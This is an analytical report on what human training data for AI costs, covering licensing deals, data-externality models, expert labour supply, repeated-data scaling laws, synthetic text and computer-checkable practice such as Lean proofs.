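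Two new schemes may eventually produce more standard prices. *Yahoo becomes first licensee of 'Spotify-like' collective AI content licensing model* (Guaglione, 2026) describes a collective licence for content used in AI search. *Google rolls out pay-per-value AI licensing program to publishers* (Davies and Guaglione, 2026) reports that Google has been expanding a "pay-per-value" programme. The collective licence covers search answers, so its fees may be a poor guide to the price of training data.

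Reddit may no longer accept its 2024 price. International Business Times' *Reddit Is Reportedly Not Renewing an AI Deal With Google* (2026) covered reports in July that the company would not extend Google's right to train on its posts. A week later, Reddit released quarterly results but announced no new data deals. Its shares fell 21% in a day, according to The Straits Times' *Reddit stock rout on lack of AI deals* (2026), although sales had risen 61%.

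Reddit's chief executive argued in 2025 that its posts were "more essential" than when it signed the first contracts. The company has discussed payments that rise as its posts become more valuable to AI answers, and it also wants chatbots to send users to its site. In October, it announced a test of a login-only version, partly to stop AI companies from scraping the site (Vargas, 2026, *Reddit Is Going Login Only. Blame Google*).

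### The cost of not having a licence

In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay about $1.5 billion to settle claims over pirated books, or about $3,000 for each of some 500,000 works. If a work averages 100,000 tokens, that is about $30,000 per million tokens, which falls between the News Corp and HarperCollins prices. This isn't evidence that those prices are right, because Anthropic paid to end a lawsuit and the amount reflects what it might have lost in court. The settlement also required Anthropic to delete data, whereas a licence would have let it keep using the books.

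Lawsuits can still affect market prices, because a publisher with a credible claim can ask for more. The Brazilian newspaper *Folha* settled its case against OpenAI with a commercial deal, as Tobitt (2026) reports in *Who's suing AI and who's signing*. Such a payment covers both the text and the settlement of the legal claim, and the total price doesn't show how much goes to each.

Developers can also buy the books themselves. 404 Media's *AI Companies Are Buying Tons of Old Books* reports that the company ISBNdb buys printed books in bulk for AI companies to turn into training data, and that it warns clients that "the optics problem is real". If a second-hand book costs $10, its text costs $100 per million tokens before the cost of scanning, or one five-hundredth of HarperCollins's price. Where the law lets a developer train on a copy it has bought, most of the licence fee pays for permission,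 legal safety and convenience.

### Archives of closed companies

Startups that shut down can sell their internal messages, emails and source code. SimpleClosure, which helps founders close their companies, handled nearly 100 such sales in a year for $10,000 to $100,000 each, according to Gizmodo's *Failed Companies Are Selling Old Slack Chats and Email Archives*, citing Forbes. At those prices, the sales would total about $1 million to $10 million.

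A startup with 20 staff who each write 1,000 tokens a day would produce 15 million tokens in three years, assuming 250 working days a year. If its archive sold for $10,000, the buyer would pay about $670 per million tokens, close to Defined.ai's general rate, while a price of $100,000 would come to about $6,700 per million.

Buyers want a record of how a whole company worked, which the price per token only partly reflects. *AI 数据公司凶猛* ("AI data companies on the rampage", 2026), an article on the Chinese site Huxiu, reports that the data company Humanlaya looks for bankrupt businesses that had about 100 staff at their peak. Suppliers use the records of such businesses to build RL environments, and they have to reconstruct how the company's messages, records and task-tracking system fitted together so that a model can work inside the simulation. Thousands of unrelated emails would be much less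 useful for this than the same number from one company.

A closed company has no customers or staff left to lose, so it will probably accept less than a working one. The startup Wormly received four offers of up to $300,000 for its code and employee communications after agreeing to a takeover by the software company HubSpot. Its chief executive refused them all, according to Financial News' *Is My Messenger Chat Training AI?* (2026). In the same article, the head of the data broker Protege says its transactions have risen from $30 million last year to at least $100 million this year, so other owners are evidently willing to sell.

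The employees who wrote the messages may object even when the owner agrees. SimpleClosure removes details that identify people, but Marc Rotenberg, who founded the Center for AI and Digital Policy, calls the privacy issues "quite substantial".

Health records can bring in far more. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas list a deal in which Tempus, a medical data company, licensed anonymised patient and genetic data for $200 million over three years. Nobody can compare that figure with the price of text without knowing the number of records, but the deal shows that some buyers will pay as much for private records as for the best-known newspapers.

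### What individuals and app users' records bring in

People who sell their own data get much less. Vana, which has more than a million users, told Axios that a typical payout was a few dollars, according to Quartz. Kazlauskas says one person's data isn't worth much alone, but data pooled from thousands or millions of people is. The buyer can easily do without any one contributor, as with single blogs in a web corpus.

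Recordings have clearer prices. Independent creators have sold unpublished video to AI companies for $1 to $4 a minute. Speech at 150 words a minute is about 200 tokens a minute, so these prices equal $5,000 to $20,000 per million tokens, although the buyer is probably paying mainly for the pictures. The person who made the recording may receive only part of the price. A Brazilian supplier told Reuters that the owners of the photos, podcasts and medical data he sold got 20% to 30%.

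Chinese developers reportedly offer much more for records of what people do inside an app. People in the industry told Huxiu that a record of one user's behaviour could fetch 1,000 to 3,000 yuan ($140 to $430 at seven yuan to the dollar), and that a work task with every step recorded could fetch about 10,000 yuan ($1,400). If each record contains 10,000 tokens, the user behaviour record costs $14,000 to $43,000 per million tokens and the work task about $140,000. These are quoted prices, and some sales may have closed for less.

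A complete record costs $1,400, about as much as the $1,300 expert-made task discussed earlier. The similar prices make sense if a model can learn from both how somebody does a piece of professional work. One model-training team told Huxiu that 10,000 to 100,000 good records could make a model fairly strong in a narrow field. At 1,000 to 3,000 yuan each, those records would cost between 10 million and 300 million yuan, or roughly $1.4 million to $43 million.

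The app's owner collects this money, not the users whose behaviour the app recorded. The founder of one already profitable app asked a contact at DeepSeek for technical advice, and the contact told the founder to give up the product and sell the data instead.

### Meta's discount for training rights

Meta has put an explicit price on permission to train. It charges software developers per token to use its Muse Spark 1.3 model, and they can choose between two versions. With the standard version, Meta doesn't train on the text they send or the model's replies. With the much cheaper "contributor" version, it may. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.3* lists these prices per million tokens:

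| Type of token | Standard | Contributor |
|---|---|---|
| New input | $1.25 | $0.10 |
| Cached input (text the model has recently processed) | $0.15 | $0.002 |
| Output | $4.25 | $0.20 |

The investor Tunguz argues that the price gap between the standard and contributor versions shows what customers' data is worth to Meta. He assumes 30 input tokens for every output token, as might be typical for an AI agent. The standard version then costs (30 × $1.25 + $4.25) ÷ 31, or $1.35 per million tokens, and the contributor version costs $0.10. The difference, calculated before rounding, is $1.24.

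That calculation treats all input as new. An agent usually resends its earlier work at every step, and Meta charges the cached price for much of it. If 27 of the 30 input tokens are cached, the average prices are $0.39 and $0.02, and the discount shrinks to $0.37.

Most of the tokens aren't human writing either, and include computer code, search results, documents the agent opened and the model's own replies. In the example with caching, a customer who uses 31 million tokens saves about $11.50, but at most 4 million of those tokens are new text. If people typed 1% of that new text, Meta gives up about $290 per million tokens of human writing. If they typed 10%, it gives up about $29. Meta may also value the other tokens, since a record of an agent attempting a real task shows where the model fails, but Meta is then paying for something other than human knowledge.

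The discount can also win customers. Meta's *Models*, a guide to the previous version, says the contributor option "lowers the barrier to entry" and gives developers room to experiment. A student who would never have paid the standard price costs Meta only the computing, and might pay full price later. Part of the discount also makes up for a lower request limit. LiteLLM's *Day 0 support* lists 100 requests a minute for the contributor version, compared with 3,000 for the standard version.

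But the data could also be worth more to Meta than the discount, since a buyer doesn't have to offer all it would be willing to pay. Many developers might have accepted a smaller discount. Those who pick the contributor version value privacy and faster service at no more than what they save, and many of those who pick the standard version probably value them more. Meta's price list doesn't show how many developers chose each version.

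Tunguz also points out that the discount on an exchange of 3,000 tokens is only $0.0037, while a verified example from a paid expert costs $5 to $50. This comparison makes Meta's method look cheaper than it is, because nobody has verified the customer's exchange. If one exchange in a thousand were good enough to train on, each useful one would cost $3.70, plus the cost of finding it.

### Why there is no standard price

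Even simple goods such as images have no agreed price in this market. In 2024, Defined.ai's chief executive told Reuters that companies generally paid $1 to $2 per image. The stock-image company Freepik was licensing most of its 200 million images for 2 to 4 cents each. A bulk discount may explain some of the gap, but Oderinwale and Kazlauskas identify deeper problems.

Buyers need to examine data to judge it, but anyone who can examine all of it can also copy it. So sellers withhold most of it until they are paid, and buyers offer less because they can't tell good data from bad. Owners of good data may refuse to sell at that price, which lowers the quality of the data still for sale. A sample helps only if it represents the rest. The best test is to train a model with and without the data and compare the results, but the buyer needs a copy to do that. Huxiu reports that Chinese labs now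 run such tests and blacklist suppliers whose data turns out to be poor, but by then the lab has already paid.

Even a full inspection of the data can't establish who has the right to sell it. Photobucket, an image-hosting site, changed its terms of service in 2023 to give itself an "unrestricted right" to sell users' uploads for AI training. In 2024, its chief executive was discussing prices of 5 cents to $1 a photo with buyers. Defined.ai's chief executive told Reuters that she avoided material from such platforms as "very risky" and preferred to buy from the people who took the pictures. The same photo can therefore be worth more from a seller with clear rights. A broker can charge for checking those rights, which adds another cost that varies from deal to deal.

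The value of data also depends on what the buyer already has. A law firm's archive might be worth a lot to a lab with few legal documents and almost nothing to one that already holds similar files. According to Huxiu, a lab may turn 100,000 purchased records into 300,000 by varying them, after which it has little use for more of the same. To sell to that lab again, a supplier who has covered one branch of law has to move on to another.

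Oderinwale and Kazlauskas compare data with grain. Grain buyers and sellers argued constantly about quality until official grades made one delivery interchangeable with another. Independent inspectors could similarly certify the quality and legal status of data without giving buyers a copy. But unlike a miller buying more wheat of the same grade, a developer gains nothing from a second copy of the same archive. Grades could therefore make data easier to trade without giving it a single price.

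## How the price changes as more data is bought

If developers bought ten or a hundred times as much data as they do today, permission to use ordinary private data would probably cost less per person, because each sale also reveals something about people who haven't sold. Expert labour would probably cost more, though the increase might be small until developers needed a large share of the best people in a field.

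### Why the second seller gets less

Economists call the effect of one person's data sale on others a data externality. Suppose Ana and Ben each value their privacy at $10, but they are so alike that a company with Ana's data can guess most of what it would learn from Ben's. Once Ana sells, Ben has lost $8 of privacy and would accept $2 for the rest. The same is true of Ana if Ben sells. If each expects the other to sell, the company can buy both people's data for $2 each, paying $4 in total, although they lose privacy they value at $20.

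If Ana and Ben each expected the other to refuse, neither would accept less than $10. The company could still pay less than $20 by buying Ana's data for $10 first and then offering Ben $2. They could hold out for the full $20 only by agreeing to refuse together. The sale is wasteful if the data is worth less than $20 to the company, but at $2 each, the company will buy it for any use worth more than $4.

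Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2022), in *Too Much Data*, model the same problem for any number of people. A platform wants to estimate a hidden characteristic of each user, such as a taste or a political view, and each user's data gives a noisy measure of their own. The leaked information about a user is the amount by which the data reduces the platform's expected squared error. A user who values privacy at v per unit of leaked information will sell for:

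price = v × (information leaked if they sell − information leaked if they refuse)

As other people sell, the platform learns more about a user who refuses, so that user's own data adds less and its price falls. If the characteristics of two similar users have a correlation of ρ, each is paid v(2 − ρ²)² ÷ [2(4 − ρ²)] when both sell, compared with v ÷ 2 when only one sells. When the correlation is above about 0.85, the platform pays less in total for both people's data than it would pay for one person's.

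The next table gives the formula's results for larger groups, with each seller's price shown as a share of what a lone seller would get. The results assume that every pair of people has the same correlation and that each person's data is half signal and half noise.

| Correlation between people | 1 seller | 10 sellers | 100 sellers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100% | 95% | 88% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 48% | 35% |
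| 0.9 | 100% | 7% | 2% |

At a correlation of 0.9, ten people together are paid less than one person would be alone. Most of the fall in price comes early. At a correlation of 0.5, the price never drops below 33%, however many people sell, because part of each person's data reveals something that nobody else's does.

In this model, people who value their privacy less than the platform values their information always sell, and their sales reveal information about others who care much more about privacy. Acemoglu and colleagues show that this harm can be so large that society would be better off with no data market. Competition between platforms doesn't solve the problem and may make it worse. Acemoglu and colleagues propose a mediator who would remove whatever a person's data reveals about others before passing it on.

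### Anonymous data and large numbers

Bergemann, Bonatti and Gan (2020), in *The Economics of Social Data*, study an intermediary that buys shoppers' data and sells it to a producer, who uses it to set prices. The intermediary pays each shopper in proportion to how much their data improves the producer's predictions. If everyone else's data explains 60% of the variation in what shoppers would pay, and one more person's data raises that to 60.1%, that person is paid only for the added 0.1 percentage points.

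The total paid to shoppers for their data depends on whether the data identifies them. If the data is anonymous, the producer can only set one price for the whole market, and an extra shopper's data adds almost nothing to what it knows. Each payment therefore falls towards zero as more people sell, and the total never exceeds a fixed limit, while the intermediary's revenue grows in proportion to the number of sellers. If the data identifies shoppers, the producer can charge each of them a personal price. Each shopper can then lose by selling their own data, so each payment stays above a minimum and the total keeps growing as more people sell.

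The fixed ceiling assumes that shoppers expect everyone else to sell. If the intermediary can't rely on that, it can approach shoppers one at a time, as the company did with Ana and Ben, and fully compensate the first. The ceiling on the total then rises with the logarithm of the number of sellers. Increasing the number of sellers from 100 to 10,000 less than doubles the ceiling.

Bergemann and colleagues also describe a case in which sharing data helps people but prices don't fall. Suppose patients differ in how much they value a new therapy, but the same health shock has distorted all their judgements. Each patient can use the others' data to correct for the shock. But the producer can't predict one patient's value from the others' data, so the intermediary has to compensate every patient in full and can't make a profit. In their model, buying data is profitable only if other people's data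 predicts a person's behaviour at least a third as well as the complete dataset.

### Does this apply to teaching skills?

Both models predict individuals' behavior, whereas a developer usually wants knowledge that people share, such as how to draft a contract. That is closer to the anonymous case, in which the payments shrink. But the models assume that sellers lose only privacy, which isn't always true of people who help train AI.

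The models partly fit private archives. A chat log contains both sides of a conversation, so when Ana sells hers, the buyer also gets Ben's messages. The people who named prices for their Facebook archives had no reason to think that all their friends were selling too, and some might have accepted less if they had thought so. But if Ben has mentioned a diagnosis online only to his doctor, other people's archives won't reveal it, so he will fear a model repeating it just as much after a million strangers have sold their data.

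An expert's main loss from helping to train a model may be future income. Suppose a model would cost each of 100,000 accountants $20,000 in lost earnings, and the developer needs 1,000 of them to train it for 200 hours each. At $110 an hour, the developer pays $22 million, while the accountants as a group lose $2 billion. An accountant who turns down the job still loses the $20,000, because someone else will do the training. The developer therefore only has to pay for the accountants' time, and a boycott would work only if more than 99% of the 100,000 accountants joined.

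However, an hour of an accountant's time costs about the same no matter how many others have sold theirs. The externality can remove the extra payment experts might want for training a competitor, but buyers still have to pay the wage.

Cheap data may also be less of a bargain than it seems, because the price falls most when people's data overlaps, and then the model learns little from each new archive. Once a model has learned what accountants have in common, the developer needs unusual cases that few accountants have seen. Those cases are closer to the first row of the table, where a hundredfold increase in sellers lowers the price by only 12%.

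### Selling the same data many times

Jones and Tonetti (2019), in *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data*, start from the fact that data is nonrival, meaning that any number of firms can use the same data at once without using it up. A kilogram of rice and an hour of an accountant's time are rival. A training task combines the two, since the hours spent making it can't be reused but a vendor can sell copies of the finished task to every lab.

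In their simplest model, a firm's output equals its labour multiplied by its data raised to a power η, which measures how important data is. If ten equal firms pooled separate datasets of the same size, each would keep its own data and gain the use of the other nine datasets. With ten times as much data, each firm could produce about 26% more with the same staff if η were 0.1.

Sharing costs this way makes data cheaper, but the number of buyers limits the saving. The Information reported that Mercor, for example, depends almost entirely on a small number of AI labs. If ten labs shared every task equally, each would save 90%. Buying a hundred times as many tasks wouldn't increase that saving unless more labs joined.

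Repeated sales can also make data less useful. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas point out that datasets age and that they lose value when test questions leak into them. A lab also gains no advantage over its rivals from a task they have all bought, which is one reason some labs pay for exclusive rights.

### How many experts are left?

The unsourced figure of $7 billion a year in *A Stargate for Data* gives a rough idea of how much expert labour the labs buy. If two-thirds of that money reaches the people doing the work, as it does at Mercor, and they earn between $50 and $110 an hour, labs buy 42 million to 93 million hours a year, or the full-time work of about 21,000 to 47,000 people. These estimates may be too high, because some of the money pays for software and existing records.

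Judging by Mercor's own numbers, most of its experts seem to do this as a side job. At $110 an hour, the $4 million a day that The Star reported would buy about 255,000 hours a week, or about eight and a half hours each for 30,000 people.

The United States has very roughly 1.3 million lawyers, 1 million doctors and 1.7 million software developers. The table below assumes that each profession supplies a tenth of the higher estimate, or 9.3 million hours a year, and that a full-time year is 2,000 hours.

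| Profession | Share of working hours today | At 10 times the volume | At 100 times the volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers | 0.4% | 4% | 36% |
| Doctors | 0.5% | 5% | 47% |
| Software developers | 0.3% | 3% | 27% |

At ten times the volume, vendors might still find enough people with free evenings. At a hundred times, they would have to persuade many professionals to give up their normal work, which would mean paying at least as much as that work does. Hiring in more countries would help. According to AITraining.jobs, only 18% of the roles it listed in early December 2026 were open to applicants worldwide.

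The shortage would come much sooner if models improved until only the best tenth of a profession could correct them. Ten times today's volume would then take 36% of the best lawyers' working hours, the same share that a hundredfold increase would take from the whole profession. Fewer of the experts' drafts would be usable, too.

That calculation is probably too pessimistic, since a lawyer who drafts worse contracts than the model may still notice its mistakes about how a local court works. Checking an answer is often easier than producing one, and a model can be excellent at one part of a job and poor at another. So developers may need people with the right narrow experience more than people who are better than the model overall.

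AI is also adding to the supply of trainers. Phoenix describes Katya, a writer who lost her work to ChatGPT and then joined a Mercor project after following an advertisement for copywriting at $45 an hour or more. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) lists laid-off professionals, underemployed writers and recent graduates with advanced degrees among the people doing this work. But displaced workers tend to have skills that models have already partly learned, so they may do little to relieve a shortage of people who can teach models something new.

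### What has happened to pay

A shortage should raise wages, but it's hard to tell how they have changed since 2024. AITraining.jobs' rate card covers only four weeks in late 2026, though it shows large differences within each profession. The best-paying companies advertised medians of $180 an hour in medicine and in finance, $141 in law and $110 in software, while the worst-paying offered less than $40 in all four. If doctors or lawyers in general were scarce, the low-paying companies would struggle to hire any. The high rates probably go to people with particular experience.

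Mercor's accounts give some indirect evidence that the supply of experts has kept up with demand so far. Its gross margin rose while its revenue grew to about 3.4 times the 2025 rate, so a smaller share of what customers paid went to contractors and other direct costs. If experts had become scarce, Mercor would probably have had to give them a larger share. This doesn't show that hourly pay fell, because customers may have paid more per hour or bought a different mix of work.

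Pay for the rarest skills may well have risen. PYMNTS reported $400 an hour for attorneys, while the Emirati newspaper البيان gave a rate of $1,000 in the headline of *الراتب 1000 دولار في الساعة.. لماذا يخشى أصحاب هذه الوظائف من المستقبل؟* (2026) ("$1,000 an hour: why do people in these jobs fear the future?"). These are the most eye-catching rates, so they are weak evidence of what most experts earn.

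Irregular work could also push rates up. Mercor paused Katya's first project two days after she started, then cancelled it. Somebody with a secure job would probably want a higher rate to give it up for work like this. This has little effect on the price while experts work in their spare time, but it would raise the price if labs needed them full-time.

### Owners and workers who refuse

Some of the most useful records aren't for sale at any price a lab has offered. Jones and Tonetti explain that a firm may hoard data, even though it would keep the original after selling a copy, because the buyer might use the data to build a better product and drive the seller out of business. Their example is software that detects skin cancer, which would improve if it learned from every hospital's images. A single hospital may gain too little from selling its images to justify helping a competitor, although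 patients everywhere would benefit.

Their solution is to let patients and other consumers own data about themselves, since they would have good reason to sell it to every interested buyer. In their simulations, this comes close to the best possible outcome. *Too Much Data* gives a reason to doubt that it would work as well when one person's records reveal a lot about others, because people would then sell too much data too cheaply. Neither arrangement deals with a law firm's working methods, which aren't data about consumers.

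Professionals have their own reason to refuse, since the models they train could take their jobs. Human Resources Director's *When the people training AI are training themselves out of a job* (2026) says that start-ups are getting professionals to "train themselves out of a career". Katya told Phoenix that being asked to train a model to do her old job depressed her, but she accepted because she was running out of money and needed somewhere to live.

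That is what we would expect from the accountants' example. A worker who refuses on principle loses a wage and doesn't stop the model from being built. Vendors' figures leave out everyone who turned the work down, so they can't show how common refusal is. Refusal would have more effect in a small speciality, where a few dozen people might know each other and could agree on terms. A union could do the same for a larger group, as the journalists at *Le Monde* did when they won a share of the newspaper's AI revenue.

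### Getting firms' knowledge from their staff

When a company won't sell its records, a lab can pay people who have worked there. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Asks Contractors to Upload Real-World Work to Train Next-Gen AI Agents* relays a Wired report that OpenAI and the data company Handshake asked contractors for work they had done in past or current jobs. They wanted both the manager's original request and the finished product, so that a model could learn from the two together.

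According to Storyboard18, the request was for actual documents, presentations, spreadsheets and computer code instead of summaries. OpenAI told contractors to remove confidential and personal information first and gave them a tool called "Superstar Scrubbing" to help. Legal experts warned that this relies on contractors to recognise what is confidential.

It can be difficult to tell a worker's skill from an employer's secret. In general, people may take their skills and experience to a new job, but not their former employer's secrets. A former banker who writes a realistic valuation of an invented company is selling a skill. If the same banker uploads a valuation prepared for a client, removing the names may not be enough, because the secret may be the bank's method, which remains in the formulas. Removing the formulas too would protect the bank but leave the lab with little worth training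 on.

A bank that sued the lab might find its case hard to prove. Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI* reports that a federal judge in California dismissed xAI's claim that OpenAI had obtained trade secrets through former xAI employees. The judge found that xAI hadn't plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used confidential information, and didn't allow xAI to amend its complaint again.

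That case was about employees who changed jobs, not contractors who uploaded files. An employer might have a stronger claim against a lab that had asked for real documents from people's current jobs. The lab could reply that it had told contractors to remove anything confidential. Many contractors have signed confidentiality agreements, so they may be easier to sue, and an hourly wage is poor compensation for that risk.

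More disputes seem likely. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* say that companies are turning to trade secret suits against competitors and former employees, partly because other intellectual property laws give AI technology little protection. If a court held a lab liable for files that contractors had uploaded, labs would have to pay employers for permission or pay experts to recreate similar documents. Either would probably cost more than paying contractors to upload files they already have.

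## What can replace bought human data

A lab that faces higher prices for human data can also try to need less of it, usually by spending more on computing power. It can train for longer on text it already has, have a model generate more text, or train the model on tasks that a computer can score.

### Reading the same text again

The cheapest substitute for new text is another pass over the old text. To work out what each pass is worth, researchers start from the Chinchilla law, a formula published in 2022 that predicts pre-training loss:

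L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters in the model and D is the number of training tokens. The other letters on the right are constants that researchers fit to experiments. E is the part of language that no model can predict. The second term is the loss from too small a model, and the third is the loss from too little text.

The law assumes that every token is new. In 2023, Muennighoff and colleagues adapted it to repeated text by replacing D with a smaller "effective" amount:

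effective D = U × [1 + R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))]

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of extra passes after the first, and R* controls how quickly repeats lose their value. If R* is 15, three extra passes make a dataset worth 3.7 times its size, almost as good as having four times as much new text. But no number of passes can make it worth more than 16 times its size.

In this formula, an extra pass never does any harm. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, trained hundreds of models and found that it can. A model that sees the same text too often overfits, meaning that it memorises the text and gets worse at predicting anything else. The simplest version of their law counts repeated tokens at full value but adds a penalty:

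L = E + A/N^α + B/[U(1 + R)]^β + P × R × N/U

P measures how strongly the model overfits. The penalty grows with the number of extra passes and with the size of the model relative to the unique text, so a developer has to stop after fewer passes with a large model. In one test with 500 million tokens and a fixed amount of computing, the best choice according to the Chinchilla law was a model with 700 million parameters trained for ten passes. A more detailed version of the new law favored 2.2 billion parameters and three passes, and the larger model predicted text better.

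Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the value of repeats directly, by finding how much new text would have produced the same loss. In models with up to 361 million parameters, a token in the second pass was worth 87% to 102% of a new one. The average value of the repeated tokens fell to half that of new ones after about this many passes:

2.7 × (D/N)^0.24

At the standard 20 tokens per parameter, that is about 5.5 passes, which makes the dataset worth a little over three times its size in new text. At 300 tokens per parameter, it is 10 to 11 passes, and the dataset is worth almost six times its size. These results roughly match the multiplier of three to five that Villalobos and colleagues used for the stock of public text. Overtrained frontier models might tolerate even more repetition, but they are far larger than any model Chai and Xiong tested.

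Repeating bought text also lowers its effective price. If a developer pays $50,000 per million tokens for a licensed book and uses it 5.5 times at the standard ratio, the effective price is about $15,000 per million tokens of equivalent new text. The saving may be smaller in practice, because Chai and Xiong found that concentrating repeats on a small part of the training text raised the loss.

### Learning more from each pass

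Developers can also change the training method so that a model learns more from repeated text. In *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (October 2026), Min trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on a billion tokens. With a conventional batch size (the amount of text a model processes before each adjustment), the model stopped improving after eight passes through the data. With smaller batches, it improved for 20 passes. Further changes, such as recombining the documents into new sequences for every pass, extended this to 32.

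Smaller batches slow training because the model needs more adjustments, and each one has to wait for the one before, so adding chips saves only a limited amount of time. Min extrapolated the results to a model with 70 billion parameters and 10 trillion unique tokens. The best run would make about 214 passes through the data and take 22.6 years on 6,144 chips. At $2 per chip-hour, it would cost about $2.4 billion, far less than the $16 billion that 10 trillion new tokens would cost at the lowest wage considered earlier. Time would therefore be a bigger obstacle than money, though Min calls the example illustrative because it goes so far beyond the experiments.

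Another change is stronger weight decay, which discourages a model from memorising by pulling its parameters towards zero. Lovelace and colleagues found that ten times the usual amount reduced their overfitting penalty by about 70%. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) combined strong weight decay with ensembling, which averages the predictions of several separately trained models. They estimate that with unlimited computing power, this combination would match a standard method given 5.17 times as much text. They also kept 83% of the benefit of an eight-model ensemble after distilling it into one small model.

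That estimate is for a dataset of only 200 million tokens. Kim and colleagues found that the gain also held in tests with larger datasets, but they extrapolated beyond those. Even if the gain persists at the scale of a frontier model, the saving comes only once. Villalobos and colleagues measured 2.4-fold annual growth in dataset size, and at that rate a fivefold saving would cover less than two years of growth.

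The methods may be more useful for specialised text, which a developer might have little of. When Kim and colleagues trained an existing model further on mathematical text, their method did better with 4 billion tokens than the usual method did with 73 billion.

Filtering works well with repetition, because a developer can discard poor text and train on the rest more times. Min cites experiments in which repeated training on filtered text beat training on the unfiltered collection, which was ten times larger. But each round of filtering leaves less text, so the developer has to repeat it more. Chai and Xiong found that more predictable text lost its value faster when repeated, so a very uniform collection may lose its value quickly.

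### Text that models write

A model can also write new text for pre-training. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 models to compare two kinds of synthetic text. One kind was web pages that a small model had rephrased in the style of an encyclopaedia or as questions and answers. The other was new textbook chapters that the small model wrote from keywords or outlines taken from web pages.

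| Training text | Result compared with web text alone |
|---|---|
| One-third rephrased, two-thirds web | Same loss 5 to 10 times faster with large datasets |
| All rephrased | No faster |
| One-third textbook, two-thirds web | Better after about 20 billion tokens |
| Two-thirds textbook, one-third web | Worse |
| All textbook | Much worse |

Kang and colleagues found a large gain from adding some rephrased text, but they compared it with training on unfiltered web pages. Part of the gain may come from cleaning up bad writing, so a developer who already filters carefully may gain less. Synthetic text also seemed to help less as the models grew, and the largest had only 3 billion parameters.

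Kang and colleagues found that models larger than about 8 billion parameters did not necessarily write better synthetic training text. If synthetic text helped by passing on the writer model's knowledge, a more capable model should have written better text. The result suggests that the benefit comes mostly from presenting what the web pages already contained more clearly or in more varied ways.

Having a model rewrite text is cheap. At Meta's standard prices, Muse Spark 1.3 could read a million tokens and write a million more for $5.50, while paying people the lowest wage to write a million tokens would cost $1,600. A smaller model would cost even less.

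The long-term worry is model collapse, in which models trained on other models' output gradually lose the rare and varied material in human writing. Kang and colleagues saw no sign of it with rephrased text, but mixtures containing textbook-style text showed some of the patterns the theory predicts. They tested only one round of training on synthetic text, while the theory is mostly about many rounds.

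A model that rewrites a web page can't add a fact that wasn't in the page or its training data. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas say that synthetic data can't fully replace real data on unusual cases and new fields, and covering these is much of the reason developers buy human data. For example, a hospital's records might show how patients with two rare diseases respond to a drug, while a model trained without such cases could only guess.

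### Practice that a computer can check

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) reports that Alpöge found the proof with Claude, the company's AI. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. According to *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026), the Lean community certified it as correct the next day.

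A mathematician reading one line every ten seconds would have needed about 47,000 hours for a single reading, which would have cost $5.2 million at $110 an hour. With Lean, people only had to confirm that the theorem and its definitions meant what they should, and that nobody had tampered with the checking.

A developer can use the same kind of check for RL. The developer gives the model a theorem written in Lean, the model attempts 64 proofs, and Lean accepts or rejects each one. An expert may have written the theorem, but nobody has to pay an expert to read the attempts, so the only added expense of more practice is computing. Genewein and colleagues mention a batch of hundreds of AI-generated mathematical manuscripts, many of them in Lean, that would have taken human referees years to read.

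This kind of practice still needs people to choose theorems that are worth proving and of the right difficulty. Alpöge also guided the search for the proof at first, though Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

Law has no equivalent of Lean, which can check whether each step of a proof follows from accepted rules. A legal argument succeeds if it persuades a particular judge, and good lawyers often disagree about whether it will. The facts may be in dispute, and words such as "reasonable" have no definition that a program could apply. A developer could wait for the court's decision, but that might take years, and a court won't hear the same case 64 times with 64 different arguments, as RL would require.

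Management has the same problem. If a mining company follows a model's advice to build a data centre and loses money, the advice may still have been sensible if, for example, electricity prices rose unexpectedly. Nobody can see what would have happened if the company had refused. A simulated company shows the result straight away, but the model then learns what works under the simulation's rules, which may be wrong about real companies.

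Computers can still check parts of the work in both fields, as the table shows.

| Field | What a computer can check | What still needs human judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Whether every step of a formal proof is valid | Whether the theorem is worth proving |
| Software | Whether the code passes its tests | Whether the tests reflect what users need |
| Law | Whether cited cases exist and deadlines are right | Whether the argument is persuasive |
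| Management | Whether the figures add up | Whether the decision is wise |

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) suggests that progress could speed up in easily checked work, such as coding and much of mathematics, without speeding up elsewhere. It also suggests that skills learned on such work might eventually carry over to tasks that are harder to check. For example, a model that has learned to find gaps in proofs might get better at finding gaps in contracts. If skills carry over well, developers will need fewer lawyers than the table suggests.

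### Tasks that models write and grade

When answers can't be checked automatically, a developer can have a model write the tasks and rubrics, attempt the tasks, and grade the answers. People then check a sample.

Suppose a model writes 10,000 tasks, and experts who earn $110 an hour spend three hours checking each of 300 chosen at random. The checking costs $99,000, or about $10 per task written, compared with $1,300 for the expert-made task priced earlier. If the experts find no faults, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of all the tasks are faulty. If they find 60 faulty tasks, they can estimate that roughly 2,000 of the 10,000 are faulty, but they don't know which of the unchecked ones are. The developer then has to check the rest, find a way to filter them automatically, or accept that the model will learn the wrong thing from about a fifth of the tasks.

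A model that writes its own questions also needs reliable answers to them. Sometimes it can start with the answer and construct the question from it. Multiplying two large prime numbers is easy and finding them from the product is hard, so a model can set factoring problems that it couldn't solve. It can also create a repair problem by breaking a working program. In law, it could delete a clause from a real contract and use the missing clause as the answer, but that answer still comes from the lawyer who wrote the contract. Without a method like this, the reliability of the model's answer is limited by its current ability in the subject.

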